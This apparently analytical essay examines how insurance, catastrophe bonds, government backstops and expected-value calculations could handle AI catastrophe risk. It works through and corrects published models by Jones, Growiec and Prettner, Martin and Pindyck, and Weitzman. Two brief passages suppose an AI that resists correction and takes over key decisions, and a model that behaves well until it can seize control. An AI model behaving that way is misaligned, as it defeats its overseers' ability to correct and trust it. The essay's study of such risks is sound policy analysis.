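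The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The firm that checked the bonds' payout conditions confirmed that the outbreak met them only in mid-April, after more than 100,000 people had died. The scheme then paid its maximum for a coronavirus, $195.84 million, to 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) cites an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States alone roughly $16 trillion, about 80,000 times the payout.

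The bonds had failed to pay in an earlier epidemic. Ebola killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2018 and 2020, but the contract also required at least 20 deaths in a second country. Strict conditions kept the cover cheaper but made it slow or useless in the emergencies it was meant for. Deaths from a known virus are also much easier to count than losses caused by AI.

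### Governments as insurers of last resort

Governments have often stepped in when private insurers would not cover a very large loss. The US did so for nuclear accidents with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under the scheme, each plant buys about $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country owes up to about $158 million per reactor, payable in yearly instalments. The two layers together provide about $16 billion.

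The operators' liability ends at the top of the second layer, and Congress has promised only to consider further compensation. This legal commitment is weaker than the one Allen (2026) describes in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which says the federal government stands behind both layers.

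The Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the worst at an American commercial reactor, cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses. No accident has yet drawn on the second layer. The Japanese government estimates the costs of the Fukushima disaster at over 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. An accident of that size would exhaust the American scheme several times over.

The scheme has a better record on pricing. Trout reports that in the 1970s nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), while the estimate in the latest government study was once in 20,000. The insurers' figure was the right order of magnitude. This is encouraging evidence that people with money at stake can estimate the frequency of rare events from little data, although it rests on very few accidents and concerns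 a technology that changed slowly.

Insurers lost $32.5 billion in the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to Trout, and then restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Banks often required such cover for loans, so major building projects stopped. Congress created a federal terrorism reinsurance programme in 2002. Under the terms Congress set in 2019, the programme applies to attacks that the Treasury certifies as terrorism once insured losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its relevant premiums from the year before, and the government pays 80% of the remaining losses. All payments stop when insured losses reach $100 billion in a year.

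When Congress renewed the programme in 2019, the Treasury had not certified any attack, not even the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. The programme had kept terrorism insurance on sale without paying a claim. Insurers pay nothing in advance for the federal cover, and Allen notes that critics regard it as a subsidy that encourages carelessness.

A government can cover losses that no private insurer can because it can borrow and repay the debt from decades of taxes. But this only works if there is still an economy to tax. In the shared example, one unit is about $300 billion for the United States. The terrorism programme's limit is a third of a unit, and the nuclear scheme's is about a twentieth. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would cost 1,200 units (a tenth of the loss from extinction), or twelve years of output. A government could move some of the remaining wealth to the worst-hit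 survivors, but it could not replace what the country had lost.

### The AI insurance market in 2026

Insurers often use nine criteria, published by the actuary Baruch Berliner in 1982, to judge whether they can cover a risk. Five concern the losses: whether they occur at random, how large they could get, their average size, their frequency, and whether the customer knows much more about them than the insurer. The other four concern adequate premiums, acceptable limits on cover, public policy and the law.

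In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied these criteria to generative AI. Allen reports that AI fully satisfied only one and failed three outright. Two of the three concern the maximum possible loss and the customer knowing more than the insurer. Allen gives the third as loss frequency in one passage and average loss in another, and there is little usable data on either.

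Many insurers have responded by excluding AI from ordinary business policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use three standard exclusions. Allen counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed for AI exclusions and says regulators approved over 80% of requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover because of an unproven accusation. But a filing doesn't always lead to an exclusion. AIG obtained the option and said it had no current plans to use it.

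Specialist insurers sell AI cover, but with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. These sums relate to ordinary commercial losses, which are far smaller than the losses from any AI catastrophe.

Correlated losses explain much of the shortage of insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. So one faulty model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford a mistake that turned into "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

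Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to manage, with some strain, AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. They warn that a disaster with $100 billion in direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion over five years, partly because insurers might suddenly withdraw cover, as they did after 2001. The lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance, and the multi-trillion estimate is a worst case, but the earlier withdrawal is good evidence that the mechanism is real.

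Legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about AI's insurability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market should develop as it did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about everyday losses. But Allen points out that the cyber market took about twenty years to mature, and that insurers could learn from a series of large but survivable breaches.

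### A mutual insurer and the problem of triggers

Trout proposes that AI companies insure one another through a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders. Each company would pay according to its activities and safety record. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) adds that such a mutual could enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and fund shared safety research.

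A mutual insurer would do little to spread the losses. With five equal members and independent losses, the standard deviation of the average loss is 45% of a single company's. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 77%. An accident at one company might also ruin the others by turning the public or investors against AI, just when they had to contribute to the payout. Reactor operators, by contrast, can pay for another operator's accident because their own plants usually keep earning money.

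Trout accepts that pooling works poorly for catastrophes and bases the case for insurance on incentives. Companies in a race have reasons to neglect safety research, because competitors share the benefits. An insurer that covers the whole industry would gain from any safety improvement that prevented claims. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) makes a similar proposal based on legal liability. If AI companies shared liability for one another's disasters, victims could claim from a larger pool of money, and the companies would have a reason to monitor each other and perhaps set up a mutual insurer.

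The main doubt is whether insurers would enforce safety. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied cyber insurance, found that insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and routinely reimbursed ransom payments. Trout replies that nuclear insurers inspect plants and rate their safety, and that serious incidents have fallen by more than a factor of ten. Government inspectors deserve some of the credit for that decline. Without a strong public regulator, a mutual insurer owned by AI companies might behave more like the cyber insurers.

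Other proposals have the government cover losses that exceed the industry's money. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) suggests compulsory private liability insurance, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses, and federal reinsurance for extreme ones. Trout and colleagues propose a similar structure that also includes catastrophe bonds. Allen describes their version as about $500 million of private cover, then an industry fund in the low tens of billions, then government cover.

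Bonds and backstops both need a trigger, and cyber insurance shows how hard one can be to define. After the NotPetya cyberattack struck the drug company Merck in 2017, Merck's insurers argued that the policies' exclusion for acts of war applied, and the dispute over roughly $1.4 billion lasted until a settlement in January 2024. Allen therefore wants any federal AI backstop to specify in advance which kinds of model failure count, how large the total loss must be, and who certifies the event.

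A definition will not settle every case. If a criminal uses a model to plan an attack on a power grid, someone has to decide how much of the damage the AI caused. A payout trigger that counts only deaths or dollars avoids this question, but it also leads to payouts for disasters unrelated to AI. A trigger based on a model's recorded actions requires the developer to keep complete logs and hand them over, even though the developer may be the company facing the claims.

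### Pricing catastrophes that have not happened

Insurers might also help estimate the missing probabilities, even if nobody buys a policy. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that underwriters, who set the price of cover, regularly estimate the probability and cost of imagined AI catastrophes. The proposal is modelled on an exercise in the federal terrorism insurance programme. The government described a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, specified the wind speed, and asked insurers to estimate their losses.

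The proposal has two separate teams. One writes a detailed scenario, such as a terrorist using AI to make a nerve agent and spreading it through the New York subway. The other, made up of underwriters, estimates how likely the event is in a given period and how much damage it would do. An agency then combines and publishes the results, and the process repeats with a new scenario.

In the model, catastrophes of type k happen at an average rate of λₖ per year and cost an average of ξₖ each, so they add λₖ × ξₖ to the expected annual loss. An analyst who relies only on past events sets λₖ to zero for anything that has never happened. If underwriters judge that a certain attack has a 1 in 500 chance each year and would cost $50 billion, it adds $100 million to the expected annual loss. Events that nobody has imagined still count as zero, so the total is too low unless the underwriters overestimate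 the losses from the events they do consider.

The terrorism exercise is a limited precedent for AI because, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge, the government mainly asked insurers for the size of the loss. Insurers know which buildings they cover near a street corner in Atlanta, but that doesn't tell them how likely a bomb is, and people dispute the probability of an AI catastrophe. Carpenter and colleagues also expect detailed scenarios to restrain exaggerated fears, but psychologists have found that people often judge a specific story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, even though it can't be. Underwriters may need training to avoid this error.

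*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) urges the federal government to run the exercise for the most severe AI dangers. It would cost little, and the damage estimates alone would help governments plan. Comparing underwriters' answers would also show whether people who price rare losses for a living disagree as much as AI forecasters do.

### Where insurance stops

Insurance against large but survivable AI losses can compensate victims, put a price on dangerous activity and make safety standards a condition of cover. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate, and the price of cover would not reflect the probability of extinction. An investor who buys a catastrophe bond cares only about outcomes in which someone is alive to repay it. If the chance of extinction rose from 1% to 10% and nothing else changed, investors would have no reason to ask for a higher return on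 the bond than on other investments, because extinction would wipe out every investment equally.

Trout and colleagues agree that no institution can insure against extinction, but suggest that insuring related, smaller losses may help prevent it. If poor control over models causes both costly accidents and extinction, an insurer that demands better controls reduces the risk of both. But a model that behaved well until it could take control would generate no claims beforehand, and its developer might even earn a discount for a clean record.

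An insurer also has no incentive to prevent losses above its policy limit. Suppose insurers had $30 billion at stake in an AI catastrophe, roughly the most that Trout and colleagues think the private market can bear, and could still pay if it happened. In the shared example, where catastrophe has a 1% probability, the programme lowers that probability by 0.2 percentage points. This would save the insurers $60 million in expected claims, so they would contribute at most about that much. The programme costs 20 units, or about $6 trillion. Its expected benefit to society is 0.2% of the full 12,000-unit loss, which is 24 units, or about $7.2 trillion.

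## Expected value calculations for AI catastrophe

Since insurers would pay for only a tiny part of the programme in the shared example, a government has to judge whether the rest is worth funding. The standard method is the expected value rule, which is to choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average result. When several probabilities of catastrophe are defensible, the decision-maker weights each by how likely it is to be right and uses the weighted mean.

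### Averaging the candidate probabilities

Let each candidate probability pᵢ have a weight wᵢ. The programme removes a fraction e of the danger, the loss is L and the cost is C. The expected net gain is then

(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃) × e × L − C.

Equal weights on 0.1%, 1% and 10% give a mean of 3.7%. The expected gain is 0.037 × 0.2 × 12,000 = 88.8 units, more than four times the cost of 20.

| Candidate probability | Gain if it is right (units) | Weight | Contribution to the average (units) |
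|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.4 | 1/3 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 24 | 1/3 | 8 |
| 10% | 240 | 1/3 | 80 |

The 10% estimate accounts for nine tenths of the expected gain. If the government drops it and weights the other two estimates equally, the mean falls to 0.55% and the gain to 13.2 units, which is too little for the programme to break even. The programme breaks even if the 10% estimate gets a weight of only 3% and the other two share the rest equally.

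Defenders of the rule see nothing wrong with this. The programme gains 220 units if the high estimate is right and loses only 17.6 if the low one is, so they think the high estimate should count for more. Critics reply that one alarming model can determine the decision even though nobody can say whether it deserves a weight of 3% or 0.3%. This is a gap in the rule, which depends on weights it doesn't supply.

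The mean under equal weights depends on how someone lists the possibilities, so equal weighting isn't neutral. Adding a fourth candidate of 0.01% would lower the mean to 2.8%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) provides a more elaborate example, in which catastrophe requires that transformative AI arrives (p₁) and takes over the main decisions (p₂), and that it either has the wrong goals from the start (p₃) or develops them later and resists correction (p₄). The total probability is p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄]. Someone who knows nothing and puts 50% on every step gets 19%, but would presumably say 50% if asked only whether there will be a catastrophe.

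The arithmetic mean is the right average for this rule because, if each estimate has a one in three chance of being correct, the overall probability of catastrophe is 3.7%. Forecasters who combine estimates often prefer the median or the geometric mean. Both equal 1% here, which would leave the programme with a gain of only 4 units after costs.

The formula also assumes that the programme works equally well whichever estimate is right, but the worlds where AI is most dangerous could also be those where safety research fails. Suppose the programme removes 5% of the danger if the 10% estimate is right and 27.5% otherwise. Its average effectiveness is still 20%, but the expected gain drops from 88.8 units to 32.1.

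### The price of a small risk

The loss of 12,000 units comes from the value of a statistical life. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use values of about that size when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones reasons that a person whose life is worth $10 million should pay 1% of that, or $100,000, to avoid a 1% chance of death. This is more than annual GDP per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, the payment comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year. This figure doesn't account for how well the spending works.

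Jones supports the calculation with a comparison to Covid-19. The pandemic threatened Americans with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and the country lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid it. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. Jones adds that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount. The comparison also sets the cost against the whole mortality risk, although staying at home removed only part of it, so it is weak evidence of how much risk such a sacrifice removes. It is good evidence, though, that a rich country can give up several per cent of its output when its people are frightened.

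### Jones's condition

The formal model has one person who stands for everyone. This person has income y, spends x on prevention and consumes the rest, c = y − x. At the end of the period there is a probability δ(x) of extinction, which falls as x rises. If V is the utility of later life and β discounts it to the present, the person maximises

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V.

At the best budget, the last dollar is equally useful in either use, so u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V. Multiply both sides by x and divide by u′(c) × c. Write s for the share of income spent on prevention, and η for the percentage by which the danger falls when spending rises by 1%. The condition becomes

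s / (1 − s) = η × δ(x) × [βV / (u′(c) × c)].

The right-hand side multiplies the effectiveness of spending, the remaining risk and the value of later life, measured in years of consumption. For a rough lower bound, Jones sets the risk at 1% and effectiveness at 0.01, which means that doubling the budget would remove about 0.7% of that risk. A life worth $10 million equals about 180 years of average consumption at $56,000 a year, so the product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

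To calculate the optimal budget, Jones needs a curve that relates spending to risk. The baseline assumes that the danger arrives after ten years and that spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, leaving a 0.75% risk. Under these assumptions, the optimal budget is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The optimal budget falls to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable, and to 8.3% if a life is valued at $5 million.

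The best budget can also be zero. This happens when ξ × T × WTP is below 1, where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years, and WTP is the most that people would pay to remove all the removable risk, as a share of one year's GDP. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3 and the best budget would be zero.

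The draft that Jones circulated in January 2025 and the March version both give the 15.8% figure, but the January draft calls spending at least 1.8% of GDP "likely optimal", while the March version says only that it "could be optimal". The abstract of Jones's chapter, published later that year, keeps the main claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered.

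### Counting the cost of all ten years

At Jones's own value of life, the baseline budget is not worth its cost. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of output, or about $134,000 per American. It lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the two drafts. One unit of income represents ten years of GDP in the calculation of how much prevention the money buys, but the value of life is set at 180 units, which is correct only if a unit is one year. The model therefore includes the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Including the cost of all ten years has the same effect in the equations as dividing the risk by ten.

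| Risk without prevention | Best yearly budget, drafts' equations | Best yearly budget, all ten years charged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

With the full cost included and the other baseline settings unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. The AI researchers' median of 5% therefore still justifies large budgets, but a risk of 1% does not.

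The rough figure of 1.8% also falls, to about 0.18% of consumption a year for ten years. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% and by $10 million gives $1,000 per person over the whole period, or $34 billion a year for the United States. Present spending outside the AI companies is probably below $1 billion, so Jones's broader conclusion that the world spends too little still holds on these inputs after the correction.

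### Ten million simulations

Because the inputs are guesses, Jones ran the model ten million times with random values. The risk varied evenly between 0% and 2%, the removable share between 0% and 100%, the effect of spending a year's GDP between 0% and 99%, the value of life between $5 million and $15 million, and the time available between 5 and 20 years.

| Version | Average best budget | Runs with zero spending | Runs with at least 1% of GDP |
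|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.1% of GDP | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| One future generation counted | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk between 0% and 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

Jones's August 2025 slides repeat these results, and Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, still gives an average slightly above 8%, with about a third of runs at zero. Both have the same unit problem, so their budgets are too high. The ranges also matter, because an even spread between 0% and 2% puts only a twentieth of the runs below 0.1%, where many sceptics would put most of theirs.

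Even with correct units, 8.1% would not be the right budget under the expected value rule. Jones finds the best budget for each set of inputs, as if the government knew them, and then averages those budgets. But a government has to choose one budget before it learns which inputs are right, so it should calculate the expected value of each possible budget across all the inputs and choose the budget with the highest expected value.

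Averaging the best budgets for each probability can give a smaller or larger budget than choosing the best one for the mean probability. In the shared example, the best budgets at 0.1%, 1% and 10% are 0, 20 and 20 units, which average 13.3. The best single budget is 20, because the programme is worth buying at the mean probability. If the only possible probabilities are 0.1% and 1%, the best budgets average 10 units, while the best single budget is zero.

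Jones ends the August slides by calling it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion. This is less than the simulations would suggest.

### Counting only people alive today

Some of the best-known arguments for preventing extinction rest on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. The shared example and Jones's baseline both leave these people out. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should leave them out too, and that much more spending is still justified.

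The case for basing this spending on ordinary cost-benefit analysis is partly political. If losing all future generations counts as overwhelmingly bad, a government ought to impose extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in risk. Voters would reject that, so a democracy can't base its policy on this reasoning. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids the problem, and officials already use it.

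Shulman and Thornley begin with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. The chance of at least one is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the rate is constant. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a population of up to 9 billion. An average American's chance of dying in one during the next decade is therefore about 1%, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

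At $10 million per life, removing a tenth of the 1% risk of existential catastrophe over the decade would save 340,000 American lives in expectation, worth $3.4 trillion, or a little over 1% of GDP a year for the decade. This argument doesn't require caring about the distant future, but it does rely on Ord's estimates, and the one for AI is the most speculative. Ord multiplied a 50% chance of human-level AI within a century by a 20% chance that it would lead to existential catastrophe. AI accounts for roughly 0.6 percentage points of the 1% risk.

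### How much danger faster growth can justify

Jones's spending model takes the arrival of AI for granted. Growiec and Prettner ask whether a benevolent planner should allow it at all, given that AI could bring both very fast growth and extinction. They compare a world without an AI takeover, where consumption grows by 1.75% a year, with one where well-behaved AI raises growth to 30%. If W₀ is total discounted welfare in the slow world and W₁ is welfare in the fast one, the planner will accept an immediate extinction risk of up to

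p = 1 − W₀/W₁.

With a 3% annual discount rate and a coefficient of relative risk aversion (θ) of 1.5, the limit is 0.28%. Almost every published expert estimate is higher, so the planner would refuse.

The limit on acceptable risk depends heavily on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The planner accepts a risk of up to about 45% at θ = 1, but only 0.00115% at θ = 2. When θ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, however wealthy people become. The closer people already are to that ceiling, the less they gain from growth and the less risk they should accept for it.

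The 0.28% limit depends heavily on how close people already are to the highest possible utility, which in turn depends on an assumption that gets little attention in the paper. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum that keeps a person alive. Their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that minimum, which would put the minimum for an American at little more than a dollar a year. At that multiple, people already have 99.5% of the highest possible utility, so growth can add almost nothing. If today's consumption is instead 50 times the minimum, roughly the ratio of average American consumption to the World Bank's extreme poverty line, the limit rises to about 9%.

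Their estimates of what the planner would pay need similar care. At θ = 1, the planner would permanently give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. But consumption in that world grows by 30% a year, so after eight years the remaining eighth is as large as total consumption today. The planner is mostly giving up future gains, so the percentage is a poor guide to how much a country should spend now. It also assumes that the spending removes the danger completely, which no known programme can do.

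Longer lives could change the decision more than higher incomes. In an earlier thought experiment, summarised in the August slides, Jones supposed that AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. People should accept a 33% risk if θ = 1, but 2% or less if θ is 2 or 3. If AI also halves ordinary death rates, even people with θ = 3 should accept about 25%, because they would be exchanging one cause of death for another.

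### Is a life worth as much when everyone dies?

Agencies derive the value of a statistical life from small risks that people face separately, such as a dangerous job or an unsafe car. Extrapolating to a large risk is awkward because income limits how much a person is willing to pay. In the shared example, cutting a 10% risk by a fifth is worth 2% of $10 million, or $200,000 per American, which is more than two years of GDP per person.

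A society may also value its survival more than the sum of its members' lives, because extinction ends every culture and project as well, or it may value it less. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, looked at asteroid defence to see what governments do in practice. Chevalier estimated that the chance of an asteroid destroying the United States or a substantial part of it was about 2.4 in a million per year. NASA's planetary defence work, which deflected a small asteroid in a 2022 test, may have halved that chance. Over ten years, this would save about 4,000 American lives in expectation, for roughly $3 billion. The implied value is about $750,000 per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's model uses for a person ten years from now.

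A value that low would reverse the result in the shared example, which uses $10 million per life. The loss would fall to 900 units. At a probability of 3.7%, the expected gain would fall to 6.7 units, a third of the cost. Even someone who believed the 10% estimate would reject the programme, because the expected gain would be only 18 units and the cost 20.

However, the asteroid figure is a poor guide to what a life is worth. If the government buys protection at $750,000 per life, it values a life at that much or more. The figure is an upper limit only if the government could have bought more protection at the same price and refused. Chevalier gets the figure by assuming constant returns, and acknowledges that other assumptions would raise it. The public also seems to care about asteroid defence. In a 2023 Pew survey, only 9% of American adults thought that NASA should stay out of it.

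Chevalier's point about who benefits is harder to answer. A country that develops a vaccine can give it to its own citizens first, but a country that prevents extinction protects everyone, so other countries have a reason to let it pay. Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence as the United States, and most of the world spends almost nothing. National parliaments may therefore never approve a budget that would be right for humanity as a whole.

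### Effectiveness and the cost of delay

AI safety has no test comparable to NASA's check of whether its spacecraft had changed an asteroid's orbit. Jones assumes both the height of the curve and its shape, including that the first dollar always does the most good.

If Jones's baseline effectiveness is right, spending 2% of GDP for ten years removes about 6.5% of the danger, a third of what the shared example assumes. At a mean probability of 3.7%, the expected gain then falls from 88.8 units to 28.7, which is only just enough for the programme to pass the expected value test.

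A precautionary budget of one per cent of American GDP, which Gilson puts at more than $310 billion a year, would take years to spend well. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that about 400 people worldwide worked on AI alignment in 2022, so that budget would have come to some $775 million for each of them. The field has grown since, and money can also buy computing power and security.

Some safety measures slow AI down, which is a cost that no safety budget records. The economist Danial Lashkari, who discussed Jones's paper at a conference, doubted that safety spending can be separated from the pace of development. In the slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari notes that most of the leading proposals for reducing the danger also affect how AI develops. Gans, an economist who attended a conference on transformative AI where Jones's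 paper was discussed, writes in *i think we will be ok* that sharply slowing AI is the only known way to deal with the danger from superintelligence, and that AI's economic value is too high for this to happen.

Gans overstates the first claim, since developers can test and monitor models without stopping work on them. But when a programme works by delaying AI, the calculation should include the cost of the delay. Suppose AI would raise economic growth by one percentage point a year, and the programme delays this by a year. Output is then about 1% lower in every later year, a loss of 40 units over four decades. This raises the total cost from 20 units to 60, and the break-even probability from 0.83% to 2.5%. A 1% probability of catastrophe no longer justifies the programme, though the average estimate of 3.7% still does. If AI would also have cured diseases during that year, some people would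 die because of the delay.

### Several catastrophes at once

A government that approves a programme to prevent AI catastrophe because the gain exceeds the cost will soon hear the same argument for preventing pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid impacts. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in 2015 that a government can't assess such dangers one at a time, because preventing all of them may not be worth the cost even if preventing each one alone would be.

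In their model, wᵢ is the largest share of consumption that society would give up permanently to remove catastrophe i if it could remove no other. The actual cost is a share τᵢ. For θ above 1, define

Bᵢ = (1 − wᵢ)^(1 − θ) − 1 and Kᵢ = (1 − τᵢ)^(1 − θ) − 1.

Society should remove the group of catastrophes with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the Bᵢ) / (the product of the (1 + Kᵢ)).

The benefits of removing several dangers add up, but the costs multiply. In an example with θ = 2, society faces two dangers. It would give up 40% of consumption to remove the severe one, which costs 10%, and 10% to remove the milder one, which costs 8%.

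| Catastrophes removed | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 / 1 | 1.00 |
| Milder only | 1.111 / 1.087 | 1.02 |
| Severe only | 1.667 / 1.111 | 1.50 |
| Both | 1.778 / (1.111 × 1.087) | 1.47 |

Removing either danger passes a cost-benefit test by itself, but the best choice is to remove only the severe one. While the severe danger remains, people expect to be poorer in future, so any further loss would hurt them more. Once it is gone, they expect to be better off, and the most they would pay to remove the milder danger drops from 10% of consumption to 6.25%, which is less than removing it would cost.

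The size of the budgets determines how much this matters for AI. If a country cut consumption by 10% to fund five programmes that each cost 2% of GDP, an extra dollar of consumption would be about 23% more valuable at θ = 2. The shared programme would still be well worth funding at a probability of 3.7%, but at 1% its gain of 24 units would no longer cover its cost, which would now be equivalent to 25 units.

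Preventing extinction by AI is worth less if something else is likely to cause extinction soon afterwards. If nuclear war and pandemics together had a 10% chance of causing extinction, saving humanity from AI would be worth about a tenth less, and reducing those other risks would restore part of the lost value.

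## Fat tails and very small probabilities

The calculations so far have assumed a fixed loss from catastrophe and probabilities of 0.1% or more. The expected value rule works much worse when the possible loss has no upper limit. It can then require a society to give up almost everything it has, either because terrible outcomes are not quite rare enough or because someone has imagined a loss so large that even a one in a trillion chance of it outweighs every other concern.

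### The dismal theorem

Climate economists ran into the problem first. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, modelled a society with limited evidence about how bad the future could be. Today's consumption is 1, and future consumption, after any damage from warming, is C. The model uses the logarithm Y = ln C, which is 0 if consumption stays the same and falls towards minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. The argument has four steps:

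1. Suppose Y follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and people know its standard deviation, s. The probability of extreme losses then falls faster than exponentially.
2. In practice people have to estimate s from n observations, and they can't rule out that it is much larger than it has looked. Averaging over the possible values of s turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution. This has a fat tail, which shrinks only as a power of the distance from the centre.
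3. If relative risk aversion is a constant η, an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), which equals e^(−ηY). This value grows exponentially as Y falls.
4. To guarantee one more unit of consumption in the future, society should give up β × E[e^(−ηY)] today, where β is a discount factor and E means the average. Exponential growth outruns any power, so the average is infinite.

More data makes the tail thinner, but for any finite n it is still a power law and the average is still infinite.

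A simpler example shows when such a sum converges. Suppose disasters can reduce consumption to a tenth of today's level, a hundredth, a thousandth and so on. The mildest has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and η is 2. The last three columns show probability multiplied by marginal utility, the value of an extra unit of consumption.

| Consumption left | Marginal utility | Each step 1,000 times rarer | Each step 100 times rarer | Each step 10 times rarer |
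|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1/10,000 | 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Sum of all steps | | 0.111… | No limit | No limit |

If the chance of consumption falling below a fraction c of today's level is proportional to c^a, the sum converges when a is greater than η. A power-law tail in consumption is therefore not enough to produce an infinite result. Weitzman's model always produces one because its power law applies to the logarithm of consumption. With a tail exponent of 10, for example, eleven successive tenfold losses are only about 2.6 times less likely than ten, but 100 times as important.

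Weitzman then made the result finite by assuming that people die below some minimum level of consumption and that death is a finite loss. The minimum depends on λ, which is like the value of a statistical life, measured in multiples of present consumption. When η is 2, society should give up a share λq / (1 + λq) of its consumption to remove a probability q of death. For a probability of 0.5%, that share is 33% if λ is 100 and 83% if λ is 1,000. In the formal theorem, the price of a guaranteed unit of future consumption rises without limit as λ does. A λ of 100 is roughly right for one person, but nobody knows the right figure for a civilisation.

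### Nordhaus, Pindyck and Weitzman's answers

The economist William Nordhaus objected to the utility function in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). He pointed out that if zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its probability of hitting is 10^(−1,000,000), whereas real societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive. He also argued that scientists know more than the model assumes. Ice-core records covering 400,000 years suggest that doubling carbon dioxide can't warm the planet by more than about 12°C, and a firm upper limit of this kind removes the infinity.

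Nordhaus also measured the tail of economic disasters, using ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The exponent was about 4.2 for all falls above roughly 15%, and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Taking 3 as a typical value, he concluded that expected marginal utility would be infinite only if risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists usually find. This seems to be a mistake, because his condition applies to the probability density, whose exponent is one lower than the one he measured. The threshold is therefore 3, or 2.4 for the worst disasters, and many economists use values in that range. This makes the data less reassuring than he suggested. The data also describe national collapses, during which the rest of the world could still trade and send aid.

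A more useful objection for policy is that the dismal theorem doesn't account for what a policy would change. Nordhaus noted that if nothing can prevent the very worst outcomes, they have no bearing on what to do, however much they add to the expected loss. The value of a programme depends only on how much it changes the tail.

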